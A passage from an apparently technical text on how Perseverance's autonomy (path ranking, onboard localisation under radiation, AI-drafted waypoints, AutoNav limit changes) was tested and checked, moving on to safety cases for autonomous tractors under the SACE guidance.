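The network would be hard to run on Perseverance. It needs 130 megabytes, about as much as the main computer's entire working memory. One prediction took an eighth of a second, but on a much faster commercial processor. On difficult ground, the network would save 3.4 seconds of checking per step compared with ENav as it normally runs, but only about 1.5 seconds if ENav also stopped at the first safe path.

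The paper leaves a trial on a test rover to future work. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) does not include learned path ranking in its list of the main changes to Perseverance's driving software.

### Finding the rover on a map

Until 2026, only people on Earth could reset Perseverance's position error. Nash, Verma and colleagues, in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, describe how the rover learned to do this on board. The work takes place on a Snapdragon 801, a commercial processor in the base station that relayed messages to the Ingenuity helicopter. The procedure, called global localisation, has five steps:

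1. The rover photographs the Sun to correct its heading. The software then has to find only how far the position estimate is off from north to south and from east to west.
2. The navigation cameras take five overlapping stereo pairs that cover a full circle.
3. The processor turns them into a picture of the ground from above, with 25-centimetre pixels, and a height map with 1-metre cells.
4. It slides both across a map made from orbit and scores how badly the brightness and the heights disagree at each position.
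5. It picks the position with the lowest combined score.

The search covers a radius of 30 metres, or about 45,000 positions on a 25-centimetre grid. In a test on 264 panoramas from Mars, the position estimates had an error of 0.36 metres, and 99 percent were within 0.93 metres of the positions that human specialists found.

Radiation makes the processor unreliable by changing bits. The team simulated conditions close to the worst in geostationary orbit, a high orbit around Earth, and estimated that about 4,313 bits would change per day in the Snapdragon, or three per minute, with nothing to correct them. The estimate for the main computer was 13 per day, all of which its memory corrects automatically. Conditions on the surface of Mars are different, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two computers than for predicting errors there.

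The effect of a changed bit depends on where it is. In an eight-bit pixel, it alters only that pixel's brightness, which hardly affects a match based on a whole panorama. In the program, it can cause a crash, and in the final answer, it could move the rover's estimated position by many metres.

The engineers therefore combined several protections, each with its own gaps:

| Protection | What it catches | What it can miss |
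|---|---|---|
| A sandbox, which isolates the program from the base station's other software | A crash that would otherwise spread | A wrong answer |
| Checksums | Files that changed in storage or during transfer | Errors in memory during the calculation |
| A time limit | A processor that has stalled | A wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Two runs with a restart in between | A bit that changes once | A fault that affects both runs in the same way |
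| Confidence scores and a maximum correction | Poor matches and implausible jumps | A convincing match to the wrong spot nearby |

A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole contents of a file. If even one bit of the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes, so the receiving computer can detect a faulty copy.

The main computer makes the final checks and is the only computer that can change the rover's position estimate. If it rejects a correct answer, the rover keeps its old estimate and may have to end a drive early. Accepting a wrong answer is much worse, because the software then narrows its safety margins around a false position.

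### Fourteen months from first test to first use

The team introduced the system in phases, first showing that the sandbox worked on the base station's processor. Next, it sent up an old panorama, which the processor located in 32 seconds, and had the rover transmit the answer to Earth without using it. After that, the rover took its own panoramas and ran the whole sequence, at first in shadow mode, so the result could not affect its position estimate.

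The first shadow test, on sol 1360 in December 2024, stopped when an image failed its checksum during transfer to the processor. Engineers sent the same files through a test rover on Earth without error and suspected a stray bit flip. On sol 1398 all the files arrived, and two runs produced excellent position estimates. The system rejected both because they differed by 1 millimetre and the rules required identical output files.

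More runs also showed small, random changes, which suggested damage to the memory. Each memory cell stores a bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks, and the chip refreshes the charge about every 64 milliseconds. Years of radiation make some cells leak faster. If a cell loses its charge before the next refresh, a stored 1 becomes a 0.

The team looked for these weak cells by writing patterns into a gigabyte of memory and reading them back immediately, then again after 5 and 30 seconds. A test on sol 1539 found 15 bad addresses, and every stuck bit was a 0. Another on sol 1556 found 27 bad addresses, many of them the same as before.

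Repeating a run protects against a bit that changes once, but restarting the processor doesn't repair a weak memory cell. If both runs stored the same data in that cell, they could produce the same wrong result. The team therefore wrote a program that claims and keeps the memory pages containing known weak cells, so that no other program can use them.

Two of this program's first three runs, on sol 1605, caused the rover's software to mark the base station as sick and stop using it. In the successful run, the program held 29 pages, and three memory tests afterwards found no errors. The engineers then had the program claim less memory while it searched for bad pages, and the next three runs worked.

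New weak cells kept appearing, so quarantine alone wasn't enough, and the team changed the rule for accepting an answer. The main computer now compares the two-dimensional position, three-dimensional position and uncertainty from two runs, and accepts the result if all three differences are within 10 centimetres. Changing the rover's permanent software can take months or years, so the engineers loaded this test as a small patch in the main computer's working memory.

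A 10-centimetre tolerance is reasonable for this task. It is less than half the width of a pixel on the orbital map and less than a third of the method's usual error, so a disagreement that small adds little to the existing uncertainty.

The rover first used a result on sol 1762, 2 February 2026, after driving 159 metres autonomously. The first run failed because one image didn't match its checksum. The next two runs produced identical results. The main computer moved the rover's estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the uncertainty in that estimate from 8.4 metres to 1.5.

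ENav enlarges the keep-out zones on both sides by the uncertainty, so a 3-metre-wide rover would have needed a corridor almost 20 metres wide before the correction and 6 metres wide after it.

The system worked again on sol 1775, when two runs agreed at the first attempt and changed the rover's estimated position by 35 centimetres. By October 2026, the rover's newest software could also check its position during a drive, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

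The matching method produced no serious outliers on 264 test panoramas, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1 percent. At one use per sol, that would mean up to nine badly wrong positions in 800 sols. The confidence scores and the maximum correction therefore still matter even if the memory works perfectly.

### Waypoints drafted by an AI model

JPL used Claude, a general-purpose AI model, to draft the waypoints for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. The model examined orbital photographs and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

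NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the mission's rover drivers set the first stretch of the second drive themselves, using photographs the rover had taken of the ground ahead. JPL's description of these routes as made "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong, at least for that drive. *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* also shows where the rover's actual track differed from the planned one.

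Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL engineers first gave Claude data and guidance from years of rover driving. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the language that rover planners use. This account comes from Claude's maker, which has an interest in the drives looking successful.

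| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Reading the orbital images and drafting waypoints | Claude |
| Planning the start of the 10 December drive | Rover drivers |
| Refining the route through a narrow corridor between sand ripples | Rover drivers |
| Testing the commands before sending them | JPL's digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover |
| Choosing a path around obstacles between waypoints | AutoNav, inside keep-in zones |

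Anthropic reports that the rover drivers divided the route through the corridor between the sand ripples more finely because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand more clearly. JPL, however, states that Claude used the same images and data as human planners. Both accounts can be true only if JPL meant the data from orbit.

People looking at better photographs were the main protection against a route through the ripples, and neither automatic check was a good substitute. The digital twin checked over 500,000 variables, but a simulation can predict slip in a particular patch of sand only if someone has supplied the right soil properties. AutoNav could avoid rocks but not soft sand.

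On two drives, Claude produced routes that needed only modest editing. The drives are weak evidence of how often it would propose a bad route, because people corrected the plans and AutoNav chose the detailed path. A more useful trial would have people and Claude plan the same drives separately, then compare planning time, the number of corrections and how often AutoNav stopped.

JPL's engineers estimate that this approach will halve the time spent on route planning, according to Anthropic. The published accounts of the drives include no timings to support this estimate. The saving would also depend on how carefully people review the drafts, and they may look less closely after a long run of good routes.

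By October 2026 the approach had apparently not become routine. Verma wrote that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to propose long-distance routes for AutoNav, and JPL said that rover planners on Earth chose the waypoints.

### Choosing where to scoop

AI Space Cortex, the experimental system that Touma and colleagues built for a Europa lander, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to choose where a robot arm should collect a sample.

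GPT-4o helps choose where to scoop but doesn't control the arm directly. A camera photographs the area, and a separate vision program divides the picture into objects, sometimes hundreds. Fixed filters remove those that are out of reach, the wrong size for the scoop, too close together or apparently metallic. GPT-4o ranks the rest by how interesting and how easy to scoop they look, and gives each a confidence score and a written reason. The arm then presses a pointed probe into the promising sites, and the system rejects any that are too hard.

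A language model also reviews battery readings, fault reports and conditions on the ground before work starts. This use is less convincing, because ordinary software can compare a battery reading with a limit and is far easier to verify. The arm's controller does have its own battery protection and can halt the arm after a fault.

Operators can change the system's behaviour in plain language, for example by telling it to be careful with the scoop or to take more risks for the next 72 hours. This is convenient, but "take more risks" has no exact meaning that an engineer can test. The fixed filters and the probe limit what the model can do with such an instruction.

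The team tested the system at JPL on a square metre of sand and simulated comet material. In the test that the team describes in detail, the model rated one of seven sites 8 out of 10 and two others medium. The probe sank 6.7 centimetres into one site and no more than 1.7 millimetres into any other. At least two of the three sites rated medium or higher were therefore too hard to scoop, and the probe prevented the arm from trying to scoop them.

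The model assessed the sites in less than 18 seconds, but checking its assessment by probing took 230 seconds, or 44 percent of the task's total of 8 minutes and 40 seconds. The arm then scooped a sample from the soft site and delivered it.

In another test, the team introduced a 30-degree error in the arm's wrist joint. A program separate from the language model compared the arm's reported position with a mathematical model of the arm, detected the mismatch and stopped the motion. The system then moved the arm through 38 positions in front of a camera and estimated the error to within about 3 degrees. Recalibration took 31 minutes, after which the arm completed its task.

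The researchers repeated the site-selection test and judged the model's choices consistent, but this judgment was qualitative and they give no error rate. The model's confidence scores are therefore hard to interpret. To learn whether a score of "8 out of 10" means an 80 percent chance of success, the researchers would have to probe many sites with that score and count how many were soft enough.

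The probe also can't check the scientific reasons for a choice. If the model labels a patch as possibly containing hydrated minerals, the probe can show only that the patch is soft. Touma and colleagues acknowledge that the model infers likely scientific value from its training rather than from a mineral analysis. A mistake about scientific value wouldn't endanger the lander, but it could waste one of the few samples the battery allows.

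GPT-4o ran on remote servers, which a Europa lander could not use. The researchers put Europa more than four times as far from Earth as the Sun is, so a signal would take over half an hour each way. They suggest running a smaller model on board, but it may choose differently, so they would have to repeat the tests with it.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A neural network produces an answer for any image or map, even one that is nothing like its training examples. Engineers can add a monitor that estimates how unfamiliar an input is and signals when the robot should disregard the network.

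One way to detect unfamiliar images is to train a second network to compress an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild the kinds of image in its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Engineers can also measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or train several networks separately and check whether they disagree.

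Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy of MIT used the reconstruction method in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017). In familiar kinds of surroundings, their robot used a neural network and drove 50 percent faster than it did with a cautious program. When the images looked unfamiliar, it went back to the cautious program.

These monitors miss some unfamiliar inputs and raise alarms about some familiar ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the familiar images. It will miss two unfamiliar images and raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct.

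Whether that false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. A rover that takes one stereo pair per metre would have about six false alarms on a familiar 120-metre drive. If each one ended the drive, the rover would rarely finish. If the rover instead used ENav's ordinary ranking for that step, each false alarm would delay the rover by a few seconds.

The rate of missed inputs is harder to measure, because engineers can't collect examples of inputs they haven't imagined. They can leave one type of ground, such as dunes, out of the training data and see whether the monitor flags it, but the monitor may do worse on other unfamiliar inputs.

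Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to whether ground is safe. A monitor trained on the ripples that Opportunity had already crossed would probably have raised no alarm at Purgatory, the ripple that trapped the rover.

### How a checker can fail

A checker can't protect against a hazard it can't measure, such as loose sand in the case of ACE. MLNav's network was trained on ACE's results, so it can't account for sand either and would tend to rank a smooth sandy slope highly. It could even lead the rover onto sand to avoid rocks that ACE would reject. A more accurate network wouldn't help, because it would only predict ACE's results better.

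The proposer and the checker can also share an error. MLNav's network and ACE use the same height map, so if stereo vision underestimates a rock's height, the network may propose a path over it and ACE may approve that path. In global localisation, both runs use the same photographs, orbital map and matching method. On a field of evenly spaced ripples, the panorama might match the map best one ripple away from the true position, and both runs would then return the same wrong position.

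A checker that rejects too much can make a good proposer useless. If half of all localisation runs contained some harmless change, two runs in a row would both be free of such changes only a quarter of the time, so the original rule, which required identical files, would have rejected most good answers. The 10-centimetre tolerance solved this because engineers knew how much error the rover could handle.

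A different task would need its own tolerance. Nash and colleagues suggest using the same processor to help place the instruments PIXL and SHERLOC on freshly ground rock, which could cut the procedure from four sols to two. PIXL has to come within 2.55 centimetres of the surface, so two calculations that agree to within 10 centimetres could still differ by almost four times that distance. Even a one-millimetre tolerance would not be enough if both calculations used the same faulty image, so the checker would also need separate evidence of where the rock is, such as pictures from another camera.

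## Testing, and changing the limits after deployment

A tolerance or tilt limit is an engineer's estimate and may be wrong. Teams check it in a series of tests, starting with cheap ones they can repeat many times and ending with tests on the ground where the robot will work.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Component checks | Whether a motor, brake or program works, and how long it lasts | Problems that arise when parts work together |
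| Simulation | How often the software fails on thousands of varied terrains | Failures caused by anything missing from the model |
| Engineering twin | Whether the real software, computers and motors work together | How the robot behaves in another world's soil and gravity |
| Field trials | Whether the robot copes with ground and light that nobody modelled | How common rare failures are, because trials are few |
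| Limited use | How the robot performs at its actual place of work | Whether it is safe in conditions it hasn't yet met |

### Wearing out a part on purpose

A life test is reliable only if its assumptions about how the part will be used are right. Perseverance's drill has a hammering mechanism that drives the bit into rock. Engineers ran a test copy for three times its expected life on the mission, and it didn't fail. In November 2022, another copy failed during tests on Earth. Verma and colleagues describe how the team then compared the rover's actual drilling with the use assumed before launch. The projected total use was lower than planned, but hammering at 31 to 37 hertz was above plan because the rover had drilled medium to hard rocks more often than expected.

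Testing one copy also reveals little about how much copies vary. If that copy survives, the test shows with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 95 percent of copies would fail. Running the copy for three lifetimes strengthens the evidence if all copies wear out at similar rates, but not if some have a hidden defect.

The rover's wheel motors have also outlasted their original test. Engineers designed them for 20 kilometres and tested them to 40. When the project asked for up to 100 kilometres, they tested the motors again, to 150. Maimone and colleagues report that this work showed the rover was using its brakes much more than engineers had originally modelled. The journalist Clarence Oxford reported in *Perseverance rover cleared for long distance Mars exploration* (2025) that brake tests were still under way that December.

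### From a quick simulation to a second rover

Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, describe how engineers tested the onboard planner that rearranges Perseverance's day. They used four test systems before the planner took control on Mars:

1. A lightweight simulation ran the scheduling method and a basic version of the plan, so that engineers could correct a badly designed test before running it on a slower system.
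2. A software-only copy of the rover ran the actual flight software six times faster than real time, which let engineers test a whole sol in about four hours.
3. A system with two real rover computers but no motors checked performance and heating more accurately.
4. The engineering twin, a nearly identical rover at JPL, ran complete plans from start to finish.

Engineers made some activities fail on purpose. In one test, they made the first activity fail and checked that the planner dropped a later activity that depended on its success. Two other activities that didn't depend on the first still ran. The team chose this arrangement of activities because operators would use it to plan drives.

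The tests covered 154 requirements and revealed 57 anomalies. Engineers fixed some in the software and handled others by giving operators new rules. A rule is quicker to introduce than new software, but it protects the rover only if people or their planning tools apply it every time.

Engineers found some problems only when they tested the whole system. Plans for several sols needed more activities than the designers had expected, so the team moved a feature for handling long lists from the planner's second release to its first. *The Verification & Validation of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover Surface Mission* (2023) also found system-level tests vital, even though each part of the operations system had already been tested separately.

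According to JPL, the planner's test campaign began in October 2021 and its first operational use was in October 2023. Perseverance was already on Mars when testing began, so engineers could adapt real plans from sols 100 to 600 to see what the planner would have done with them, rather than guess what a typical day would look like.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Engineers testing navigation software want to know how often it would put a rover in danger. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes a simulator for the navigation software ENav. One program runs ENav, and another simulates the rover's movement, the settling of the ground and wheel slip, and generates the stereo data the rover's cameras would supply. In each run, ENav has to reach a goal 80 metres away, and it fails if it finds no path, runs out of time or breaks a safety limit.

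Engineers need to count these failures separately, because finding no path delays the rover by part of a day, while breaking a safety limit could end the mission. The researchers measured performance over 780 runs on complex terrain. If 70 percent of such runs succeed, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough for a rough comparison of two planners, but estimating the rate of rare accidents requires far more runs.

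Suppose each run has the same chance p of breaking a safety limit, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, engineers set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
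|---|---|
| 143 | 2.1% |
| 780 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a failure rate of 0.1 percent per 80-metre run, a robot that drives ten kilometres, the equivalent of 125 runs, has about a 12 percent chance of failing at least once. Engineers would need about 37,000 runs without a failure to show that this chance was below 1 percent.

If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16 percent. Engineers can't claim the original figure by fixing the fault and discarding that run. They have to test the corrected software on new terrains, because they chose the correction to suit the old ones.

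The runs also have to be independent. If engineers generate 30 terrains and start the rover from 100 places on each, they get 3,000 runs, but all 100 runs on one terrain may succeed or fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 3,000 runs provide no more evidence than 30 independent runs, which puts the bound near 10 percent.

Even 3,000 independent runs don't test terrain that the simulator never generates. If 5 percent of the real route is a kind of ground missing from the simulation, and the rover fails on a tenth of it, the true failure rate is at least 0.5 percent. That is five times the 0.1 percent bound, and more runs of the same simulation wouldn't reveal the difference.

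### How far simulation carries over

Simulation is most reliable for hazards that depend on the shape of the ground. Software can generate rocks of any size and place them anywhere, and the suspension follows the same geometry in simulation as on Mars. Engineers can also measure a real camera's errors and add them to the simulation. Doing so made the simulated results for ACE, ENav's clearance test, agree with those from a test rover.

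Soil is much harder to simulate. A simulator needs values for wheel slip and for how soil deforms under load, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that the terrain's shape alone may not be enough to determine them. For ground that no rover has touched, engineers have to use values from ground that looks similar.

Driving the twin on real sand only partly solves this. Gravity on Mars is 38 percent of Earth's, so a twin with the same mass as the rover presses on the ground about 2.6 times as hard as the rover does on Mars. Engineers can build a lighter test rover to match the load on the wheels, but the sand grains still have their Earth weight, which affects how they pack and flow.

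Engineers can check the simulator by having it predict each drive before the rover makes it. Suppose it gives a range of slip that should be right for nine drives in ten, but only six of the next ten drives fall inside it. If the range were correct, a result this poor would happen about once in 80 times, so engineers should suspect the soil model and widen its predictions.

People's predictions need the same check. According to Verma and colleagues, the team expected the boulders west of Emerald Lake to be difficult for AutoNav, but they were fairly easy. The team also underestimated how difficult Summerland Trail would be.

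### Two months without AutoNav

From sol 1096 (20 March 2024) to sol 1159, people had to plan Perseverance's drives through boulder-strewn ground where AutoNav, with its conservative settings, could not find a path. Their 35 drives averaged 43 metres per sol, compared with 130 for the mission's AutoNav drives. At the higher rate, AutoNav would have covered the same 1.5 kilometres in 12 drives. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human planners, because AutoNav's average came mostly from easier ground. But 43 metres was also far below the mission designers' target. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes a reference mission with 12 kilometres of driving in 85 sols, or 141 metres per sol.

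Project managers told the robotic operations team to improve AutoNav's performance and look for another route. In April 2024 the team formed the Autonav Roundtable, which included the people who plan drives, the people who analyse them afterwards, and current and former team members who had developed ENav. The developers were important because they knew why ENav had its original settings.

The group collected stereo images of the difficult ground and classified every AutoNav-related fault of the mission. It reviewed the software's design and settings, and restored the terrain simulator from ENav's development. It then made these changes:

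| Setting | Before | After | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest tilt AutoNav may plan for | 16° | 20° on sol 1124, 24° on sol 1246 | Design review; thousands of simulations before the step to 24° |
| Clearance required under the belly | 25 cm | 20 cm | Confirmation that the extra 5 cm was unnecessary |
| Slip at which an AutoNav drive stops | 60% | Up to 80%, from October 2024 | Slip tables matched to each region |

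The team also raised the limit on average current across the drive motors from 1 amp to 2, and began including wheel travel during turns on the spot in its slip calculation. It did not change the tilt limit, so the rover would still stop if its measured tilt passed 25 degrees.

These were changes to settings, which operators can send to the rover without replacing its software. Another 12 changes to ENav needed a new software version, which Perseverance didn't start using until August 2025.

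### What happened after the changes

The team first raised the planning limit on sol 1124, to 20 degrees, but people still had to plan the drives for another 35 sols. The rover left the difficult ground by a new route down into a flat river valley, once it had passed the deepest sand ripples there. Nobody knows whether the full set of changes would have taken AutoNav through the boulders.

The climb towards the crater rim was a clearer test. Verma and colleagues report that no more drives ended for lack of a path with the planning limit at 24 degrees. But slip stopped four out of five drives between sols 1251 and 1264, three of them while AutoNav was in control.

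The rover was driving almost straight up a steep slope of loose sand. The old 16-degree limit had kept it off such slopes. The simulations had predicted that driving would remain safe and successful. The rover stayed safe because a separate check stopped it when it slipped too much, but the prediction of success was too optimistic for this ground.

Five drives were enough to show that something was wrong. If slip normally ended one drive in 20, four or more such stops in five independent drives would happen by chance about one time in 33,000. A short trial can reveal a common problem, but it can't show that a serious one is rare.

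The team then raised the slip limit, which had been ending the drives. This is harder to justify than raising the planning tilt limit, because more slip gives the rover more opportunity to dig itself in. For every metre of progress, the wheels turn through 2.5 metres at 60 percent slip and 5 metres at 80 percent.

The best argument for raising the limits is that the team paired the change with the regional slip tables, so ENav allows for the extra slip when it assesses a path. The higher limits also stopped the rover on bad ground. Maimone and colleagues report that many drives on Summerland Trail ended early even with them.

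According to Townsend and Maimone (2024), in *Remotely Controlled Mobility*, AutoNav first drove at a tilt above 20 degrees on sol 1296, in October 2024. Operators had first allowed this 50 sols earlier.

The changes appear to have worked. From sol 1265 to sol 1710, AutoNav chose the path for about 78 percent of the distance, up from 75 percent before, even though this period included the climb to the rim. Better routes and the new software version probably helped too.

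In October 2026, Verma listed the 24-degree limit, the 20-centimetre clearance and the changing slip tables among the updates that had prepared the rover for difficult terrain. The team had also nearly doubled the current limits for the steering motors and begun driving across slopes to help the wheels grip exposed bedrock.

### When the twin wasn't available

Operators use the twin to test commands before sending them to Mars and to practise recovering from faults, according to Tech Briefs. Engineers also use it to run new driving software on a complete rover for the first time. But the twin was unavailable while they developed the version that Perseverance began using on sol 1151, and that version reached Mars with two errors.

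Two software faults affected the rover's global localisation. After correcting the rover's position on the orbital map, the software failed to update its record of where its terrain map lay relative to the rover. A command meant to check a file's checksum also changed the checksum stored in the file.

The first error was potentially more dangerous. If the software moved the rover's estimated position by a metre without adjusting the map to match, the map could show a rock a metre from its true position relative to the wheels. The second error could make a good file look damaged, which would more likely have stopped the process than caused it to use wrong data.

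Engineers found both errors in later system tests and had patches approved within days, but too late for that release. The errors did no harm because the rover wasn't yet using localisation results. The team was introducing the function in phases, which left time to find the mistakes. Both errors were where one part of the system passes information to another, which is where tests of separate parts are weakest.

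A second gap opened in the summer of 2024, when engineers needed wheel motors for the life tests, had no spares, and took several from the twin. When they began testing the next software version that November, the twin couldn't drive. It could drive again in March 2025, but with its middle wheels rolling freely. Layoffs and budget cuts had also left fewer people to do the work.

Managers postponed the final review from 5 May to 17 June 2025, but the driving tests still weren't finished. They required the team to finish the tests only for changes it couldn't turn off. The new version went to Mars in August with its untested driving features disabled, and some remained off for months.

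This was a reasonable compromise, since the rover didn't depend on the untested features. Such a compromise works only if engineers have tested the off switch and operators know which features they may turn on. But the project could have avoided the delay with a spare set of motors. A team that expects to change a robot's software for years should maintain the twin as carefully as the robot.

### Who may change a limit

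Perseverance's operators can choose among slip tables prepared by specialists, because the operators have the latest measurements from the ground. Changing a limit calls for a wider review that includes people who know what the old value was protecting. After testing a full software release, the project also polls a group of approvers before sending any of it to Mars.

Engineers on other robots could use a similar procedure:

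1. Show from the robot's records that the limit is blocking ground that people can safely cross.
2. Find out why earlier engineers chose the old value. A limit may protect against a hazard that its name doesn't mention, as the 16-degree tilt limit did with slip.
3. Run the old and new values on the same simulated terrains, and examine every case in which the new value does worse. Include ground that ought to make it fail.
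4. Hold fixed a separate limit that uses a different sensor and stops the robot before serious harm. For Perseverance's planning tilt, this was the 25-degree stop.
5. Have someone approve the change who doesn't gain from the extra distance or the extra science.
6. Start with limited use, and write down beforehand which results will reverse the change.

Holding one limit fixed also restricts how far engineers can raise another. Perseverance's planning limit is 24 degrees and its stop is at 25, so its engineers have almost no room to raise the planning limit again. To raise it further, they would also have to raise the stop, and simulations of path planning wouldn't be enough to justify that. They would need to know the tilt at which the rover begins to slide or tip on the terrain it would cross.

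### Using margin and wearing it away

Operators sometimes make a one-time exception to a guideline without changing it. On sol 1456, Perseverance's team wanted to grind a rock named Great Mountain, whose surface was rougher than the guidelines allowed. The drill braces itself with two stabilisers, and the team accepted the risk that they would slip. A slip rarely endangers the hardware, but recovery often takes a sol or more. The stabilisers slipped early in the attempt, the force pressing the drill against the rock fell by 104 newtons, and the rover made no usable patch.

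On sol 1565 the team tried a small rock named Drakes Point, after deciding that the attempt might fail but wouldn't damage the rover. The rock moved under the drill until a force check stopped the work. By then the patch was deep enough to study.

Both decisions were defensible because the team had considered the worst possible result. Later treating Drakes Point as proof that small rocks are safe to grind would be dangerous, however, because the team would be relaxing a guideline based on an attempt that ended in a fault.

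NASA made a mistake of this kind before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion, but when the gas in one case burned a third of the way to the point of failure, officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong and couldn't be used as evidence of a safety margin.

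Perseverance's team reduced the belly clearance after confirming that the rover didn't need the extra 5 centimetres. A team that reduced it because nothing had hit the belly so far would be eroding its safety margin. So would a team that raised its planning tilt limit by 2 degrees after every ten drives without an accident. Five increases would take the limit from 16 degrees to 26, past the 25-degree stop, and the team would then be tempted to raise the stop as well. Yet each set of ten accident-free drives would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of an accident was below about 26 percent per drive.

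## Making the safety case when people are nearby

Perseverance's team risked only the rover when it reduced the clearance under the rover's belly, but a farmer who sends a driverless tractor into a field of maize could kill someone walking there.

People are harder to allow for than rocks because they move. A person can step out from between two crop rows, turn back or bend down out of view, so a check made before the machine moves is soon out of date. A tractor also has less time to react than the Perseverance rover. At 2 metres per second, the tractor reaches a hazard one metre ahead in half a second, while Perseverance takes 24 seconds.

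Engineers set the detector to stop the tractor even when it is unclear whether a person is there, because a needless stop takes a few seconds and a missed detection can be fatal. They still have to limit needless stops, because a farmer whose tractor keeps stopping for moving leaves will look for a way to switch the detector off.

In a forest, trunks hide people, and a harvester felling a 25-metre tree can kill someone 25 metres away. Foresters usually keep people at least 50 metres back. In a damaged building, the people a robot is looking for may be lying still, half buried and grey with dust, and a detector trained on people standing up may miss them.

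### The parts of a safety case

A company that wants to use a robot near people has to convince others that the robot is safe. It does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Suppose a company has built an autonomous tractor that works in maize taller than a person.

| Part | What it does | Example for the tractor |
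|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the case must establish | The tractor stops before it touches a person in its path |
| Context | States the conditions the claim covers | Maize up to 2.5 metres high, daylight, level ground, speeds up to 1.6 metres per second |
| Argument | Connects the evidence to the claim | The detector finds the person in time, the brakes stop the tractor in the distance left, and the tractor also stops if the detector fails |
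| Evidence | Supports each step of the argument | Detection trials with dummies, brake tests on wet soil, tests with deliberate faults |
| Assumptions | States what the argument takes for granted | Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second, and the farmer keeps the sensors clean |

The speed limit comes from a calculation, in which all the numbers are illustrative. The detector takes 0.5 seconds to report a person and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, so the delay t is 0.8 seconds. The brakes then slow the tractor at a = 2 metres per second squared. If the tractor moves at speed v, the person walks towards it at speed u, and the company wants a metre to spare, the detector must find the person at least

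vt + v²/2a + u(t + v/a) + 1

metres away. The first two terms are the tractor's stopping distance, and the third is how far the person walks before it stops.

Suppose the detector reliably finds a standing person from 8 metres away through the leaves, but finds someone lying on the ground only from 3 metres.

| Tractor speed | Distance needed, person walking towards it | Distance needed, person lying still |
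|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 5.3 m | 2.9 m |
| 2 m/s | 6.3 m | 3.6 m |
| 3 m/s | 9.1 m | 5.7 m |

The company could have justified a speed limit of about 2.6 metres per second if it had tested only with people on their feet, but the tests with a person on the ground lower the limit to 1.6 metres per second.

The calculation assumes that the detector works every time. If the company runs 300 independent trials with no misses, it has shown with 95 percent confidence only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 percent of people. If it sells 1,000 tractors and each encounters someone in the crop five times a year, a 1 percent miss rate would mean 50 missed people a year. The company would need about 15,000 trials with no misses to show, at the same confidence level, that the fleet would miss fewer than one person a year on average.

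A second detector with the same 1 percent miss rate would cut the fleet's misses from 50 a year to one every two years, if its errors were independent of the first detector's. But thick, wet leaves can block a camera and a laser scanner at once. If that happens in 1 percent of encounters with people, the second detector would prevent almost none of the misses. It might be more effective for the company to change the tractor's operating conditions, for example by keeping it out of any crop above waist height.

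### SACE, for the whole machine

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), sets out an eight-stage procedure for building such a case. The first edition appeared in 2022, and the July 2026 revision mainly changed the last stage. The shuttle bus and farm robot examples below come from the guidance, and the tractor is the one described above.

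1. Operating context. Engineers define what the machine does by itself, the conditions in which it may do so and the scenarios it will meet. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they should list adults and children separately, because "people" is too coarse. For the tractor, they should also list people lying down.
2. Hazardous scenarios. For each decision the machine makes, engineers compare what is really there with what its software has recorded. The tractor's worst combination is a person in its path, no person in the software's record and a decision to keep going.
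3. Safe operating concept. Engineers write rules for the behaviour of the whole machine, such as always keeping enough distance to stop. They can also define a smaller set of conditions for use after a failure. A shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors, for example, may carry its passengers to safety only at low speed.
4. Safety requirements. Engineers divide each rule among the machine's parts. For the tractor, "stop before touching a person" becomes 0.5 seconds for the detector, 0.3 seconds for the brakes and a minimum deceleration. Someone has to check that the pieces still add up to the original rule.
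5. Design. Engineers add backups, ways to tolerate faults and monitors that run during operation. Two identical cameras would fail in the same glare, so a backup should work in a different way.
6. Hazardous failures. Once engineers have chosen the parts, they look for new dangers that the choice has introduced. A shuttle's cameras might judge its distance from the footpath badly in low, bright sun.
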